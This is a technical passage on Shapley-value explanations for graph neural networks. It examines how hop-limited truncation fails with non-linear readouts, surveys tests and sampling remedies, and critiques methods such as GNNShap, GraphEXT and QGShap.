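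A gap of zero does not prove the assumption. If another distant pair had an interaction of −0.8, the two interactions would cancel and the gap would be zero. Repeating the comparison for random coalitions makes such a cancellation less likely to go unnoticed. Each repetition compares $\nu(T)$ with the sum of the permitted interactions among the members of a coalition $T$, and requires one new run of the model.

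Suppose each node enters the coalition with probability one half. If the only distant interactions are between pairs, a standard result about polynomials implies that at least a quarter of all coalitions have a gap. The chance that none of 20 random coalitions has a gap is then at most 0.3%. For interactions among as many as six nodes, the guaranteed fraction falls to 1 in 64, and the chance that none of even 100 random coalitions has a gap could be up to 21%.

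The approximate version of GraphSHAP-IQ can hide this warning sign because it assigns the gap to the largest receptive field it has not fully evaluated. With a non-linear readout, the total would then look correct even though part of the credit belongs to nodes that share no receptive field.

The comparison also becomes too expensive when receptive fields are large.

### Testing distant nodes directly

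Testing individual pairs avoids this cost. For two nodes $i$ and $j$ and a background coalition $T$ that contains neither, four runs give

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = \nu(T \cup \{i,j\}) - \nu(T \cup \{i\}) - \nu(T \cup \{j\}) + \nu(T).$$

Muschalik and colleagues use this quantity to define interaction scores. If the two nodes are more than $2L$ hops apart and the readout is linear, the quantity must be zero for every background. Testing 50 pairs against 10 backgrounds takes 2,000 runs, however large the receptive fields are.

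The joint effect of two nodes can depend on the background. In the four-node path with the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-9)$, the two end nodes have no joint effect when the middle nodes are masked, but a joint effect of 1 when they are unmasked. With max pooling, two of the five equally strong nodes have a joint effect of −1 by themselves and none once a third is present. The backgrounds should therefore include the empty coalition, all the remaining nodes and random coalitions in between. The individual results should also be examined, since effects with opposite signs can cancel in the average.

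The same formula works for groups of atoms, such as two NO₂ groups A and B, with each group masked or unmasked as a whole. These groups are a good place to start because strong interactions are most likely between parts of the molecule that each have a large effect.

A test of selected pairs can still miss the pairs that matter. It can also miss joint effects in larger groups whose members are all fairly close together, such as atoms 1, 3 and 5 in the earlier six-atom ring. Testing their three-way effect takes eight runs per background, instead of the four needed for a pair.

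### Comparing truncated scores with full ones

One can measure how much truncation changes the scores by calculating the full and truncated versions from the same random orderings. The full version measures each node's contribution when it is added to all the nodes that precede it in the ordering. The truncated version keeps only the preceding nodes within $L$ hops. The average difference over many orderings estimates the truncation error.

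In the four-node example, suppose the ordering is 4, 2, 1, 3. When node 1 joins nodes 2 and 4, the output rises from 2.5 to 4.9, so node 1 contributes 2.4. With a one-hop truncation, node 1 joins only node 2, and the output rises from 0.9 to 2.5, so node 1 contributes 1.6, which is 0.8 less.

Using the same orderings for both versions usually reduces the noise, because they then share part of the randomness. For a 30-atom molecule, computing both contributions for every atom takes at most 91 runs per ordering, so 100 orderings take at most 9,100 runs.

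A difference at $L$ hops can come from sets of nodes that no receptive field contains, or from permitted interactions that the truncation omits. If the comparison is repeated at $2L$ hops on an undirected graph, any remaining difference beyond sampling noise must come from such sets. Finding no difference does not rule them out, because nodes within $2L$ hops of each other can also form them.

### Sampling over all nodes

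If a model fails the checks, the most general remedy is to estimate Shapley values with every node as a player. Permutation sampling gives unbiased estimates by averaging each node's contributions over randomly sampled orderings. The contributions in each ordering add up exactly to $\nu(N) - \nu(\emptyset)$, so the estimates satisfy efficiency even with few samples.

With 1,000 orderings, a 30-atom molecule takes about 29,000 model runs. This is about a ninth as many as SubgraphX used per molecule on Mutagenic, although SubgraphX also searches for a subgraph. If the output is a probability, the standard error of each score is at most 0.032 and usually smaller.

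This removes the locality error, whether it comes from the output network, the pooling, the softmax or a virtual node. Sampling error remains, and the network's outputs on heavily masked graphs are still unreliable. The scores also do not show which nodes act together.

*TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026) applies permutation sampling to networks that represent atoms, bonds and rings separately. Each atom, bond and ring is a player, and the game has no hop limit. Removing a player sets its features to zero, cuts its connections and excludes it from pooling. The estimate therefore includes any interactions created by a non-linear readout or by changes in the number of pooled items. A molecule with 30 atoms, 31 bonds and two rings has 63 players, so each ordering needs about twice as many model runs as it would with atoms alone.

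KernelSHAP estimates the same values by fitting a weighted regression to the outputs for sampled coalitions. The weight of a coalition $S$ is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The regression gives the exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition and the scores must satisfy efficiency. Muschalik and colleagues describe GraphSVX's approach to graph prediction as an application of KernelSHAP, so the approach makes no assumption about receptive fields.

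*GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024) raises a separate concern, that GraphSVX samples mostly very small and very large coalitions and so can miss effects that appear only at sizes in between. GNNShap instead samples every coalition size in proportion to that size's total weight. With 30 players, it draws about an eighth as many coalitions of 15 as single-player coalitions. Akkas designed this rule for node predictions, but it would work for graph predictions too.

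### What other remedies repair

Explaining the logit instead of the probability removes the interactions that softmax creates. With feature masking and an otherwise linear readout, this is enough for the theorem to hold again. It does not remove the interactions created by max pooling, a multi-layer output network or a virtual node.

With three or more classes, explaining the predicted class's logit also leaves out nodes that affect only the competing classes. Explaining the difference between that logit and a competitor's can include them, and this difference is still linear in the pooled vector. In the earlier three-class example, the node that raised a competitor's logit lowers the difference from 2 to 0, so it receives a score. The scores then explain why one class's logit was higher than the other's, but not what determined the probability.

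Widening the truncation from $L$ to $2L$ hops restores the permitted interactions that SubgraphX and SAME omit. The score is then exact for a linear readout, apart from any sampling error, but the error may remain large for a non-linear readout. In the 30-node ring with squaring after pooling, a four-hop truncation still lost 70% of each node's value.

Reporting interactions alongside node scores solves a different problem, which exists even when the Shapley values are exact. The table shows three ways groups A and B could produce an output of 1.

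| What produces the output | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either group is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both groups are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases, but a chemist who wanted to make the molecule less mutagenic would need to know which case applies. Removing one group would halve the output in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second and reduce it to zero in the third.

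A 30-atom molecule has 435 pair scores, and these can hide interactions among larger groups. Sampling variants that set the scores of distant pairs to zero are unsuitable for models with a non-linear readout, because they would erase the interactions between distant nodes that the explanation is meant to include.

### Fitting a simpler function to the game

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) takes another approach to networks with non-linear readouts, treating them as black boxes. It runs the network on a sample of coalitions and fits a simpler function, called a surrogate, to the outputs. It then calculates Shapley values and interactions from the surrogate without running the network again.

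The surrogate is a tensor network, a set of small tables, one for each node. Tables for neighbouring nodes are linked, and each link has a limited capacity $\chi$. The effects of distant nodes must pass through the links between them. The paper calls this a locality assumption and suggests a larger capacity, or a different arrangement of links, for dense long-range interactions.

This assumption is milder than a hop limit. Suppose one cuts a chain of atoms in two and the output is the square of a sum, with $a$ the contribution from the left part and $b$ the contribution from the right. Then

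$$(a+b)^2 = a^2 + 2ab + b^2,$$

which consists of three products of a left term and a right term. A capacity of 3 is therefore enough at every link, however long the chain is. The surrogate can represent this game exactly even though every pair of atoms may interact. It has more difficulty with an output network whose response does not break down into a few such products.

One can check the surrogate's fit on coalitions it has not seen. The paper uses $R^2$, the share of variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, to indicate accuracy. A low value suggests that the surrogate needs more capacity or more samples, but a high value is less informative if the test coalitions rarely contain the combinations that matter.

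On molecular benchmarks, *TN-SHAP-G* reports a cosine similarity above 0.99 with exact Shapley values from as few as 50 runs per explanation. This is promising, but cosine similarity compares only the relative sizes of the scores, so scores that were all half the exact values would still get a similarity of 1.

### Choosing a remedy

For graphs of up to about 20 nodes, running the network on every coalition is often the best choice, since it gives exact values for any readout. For larger graphs with a linear readout, GraphSHAP-IQ can give exact values for the logit if the receptive fields are small enough. With a non-linear readout, permutation sampling is the safest default because sampling more orderings reduces its error, while a truncation's error can't be reduced this way.

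Someone who needs a connected subgraph can keep SubgraphX's search and remove the hop limit from its scores. Judging by the earlier timings, this adds little running time if the number of samples stays the same. A surrogate is worth trying when each run of the network is slow, provided one compares its scores with exact values on some small graphs.

If truncated scores agree closely with full scores on a representative set of graphs, it is reasonable to keep the truncation for that network and dataset. This agreement does not justify truncation for a network with a different readout or for much larger graphs.

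### Newer methods

Several newer methods also use Shapley values, but not all of them rely on the receptive-field assumption. GNNShap and *GISExplainer* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explain predictions about single nodes. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks via Structural Externalities* (Wu, Hao and Fan, 2025) introduces GraphEXT, which explains both node and graph predictions. *QGShap* (2025) uses a quantum algorithm to explain graph predictions.

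| Method | Players | Value of a coalition | Locality limit | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNShap | Edges | Output for the target node | $L$ hops from the target | Real networks, including Cora (2,708 nodes) |
| GISExplainer | Edges | Probability of the target's true class | $L$ hops, connected coalitions only | Seven networks of 700 to 19,717 nodes |
| GraphEXT | Nodes | Sum of the outputs for its connected pieces | None for graphs; $L$ hops for nodes and links | Six datasets |
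| QGShap | Nodes | Output with other nodes' features set to zero | None | Graphs of up to 8 nodes |

GNNShap explains only node predictions, so its limit to the target node's neighbourhood is correct. Akkas also removes edges within this neighbourhood whose messages cannot reach the target within the network's layers. For a two-layer model on the Cora citation network, this removes an average of 78 players per explanation. In a graph convolutional network, removing these edges is exact only if the remaining messages keep their original weights.

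GISExplainer builds a connected explanation outwards from the target, adding one edge at a time. It chooses edges by the strength of the interactions within the resulting subgraph, counting negative interactions as well as positive ones. When Xian and colleagues tested it on two-layer networks, it recovered only part of some rings and grids because these extended more than two hops from the target. A two-layer network cannot use the missing parts to classify the target, so omitting them is not an error.

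But restricting the calculation to connected coalitions can cause errors. Suppose a target node $v$ has neighbours $a$ and $b$, and $b$ has another neighbour $d$. The output is 1 if the message from $d$ reaches $v$ through the edges $b$–$d$ and $v$–$b$, and 0 otherwise. Each of these two edges has a Shapley value of 1/2. With the usual Shapley weights, GISExplainer's shortcut gives $b$–$d$ the correct value but $v$–$b$ only 1/6, because it omits the case where $v$–$b$ joins a coalition of $v$–$a$ and $b$–$d$, which share no node.

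GraphEXT has no hop limit for graph predictions, but it assumes that a graph's disconnected pieces have additive effects. Wu and colleagues justify this by noting that separate pieces cannot exchange messages, but that does not guarantee additivity if the readout combines the pieces. The typical classifier they describe has average pooling, a multi-layer perceptron and probabilities as output, and each of these generally breaks additivity when one removes nodes. For example, if two separate pieces each give a probability of 0.9, GraphEXT assigns them a joint value of 1.8.

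Wu and colleagues present the graph's structure as an externality, meaning that a coalition's value can depend on how the other players are grouped. But their formula for the value uses only the edges inside the coalition, which stay the same however the remaining nodes are grouped. The externality therefore has no effect, and the score reduces to the Myerson value. Like the Myerson-Taylor index, it assigns part of the credit for distant interactions to the nodes in between.

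For node predictions, GraphEXT can miss interactions inside a single receptive field. It always keeps the target, but it evaluates each connected piece of the remaining coalition separately. In the three-node path with node 2 as the target, nodes 1 and 3 affect the output only together. GraphEXT evaluates each of them separately with the target, gets 0 both times, and adds the results to get 0, although the network's actual output is 1.

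QGShap avoids the locality assumption by running the network on every non-empty coalition, which takes 255 runs for eight nodes. The quantum algorithm then combines the outputs into Shapley values, but an ordinary computer could calculate these from the same outputs almost immediately. The experiments on two datasets took about 31 and 42 hours because the researchers simulated the quantum computer on conventional hardware.

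The explained network has a multi-layer output, so its readout can in principle create distant interactions. But each graph in Bridge, one of the two datasets, is a pair of small rings joined by an edge. Every node is at most three hops from either end of that edge, and the network has three layers, so the receptive field of either end contains the whole graph and no interaction can lie outside it. SubgraphX also identified the joining edge in every test graph, but this is not evidence that its truncation would work on larger graphs.
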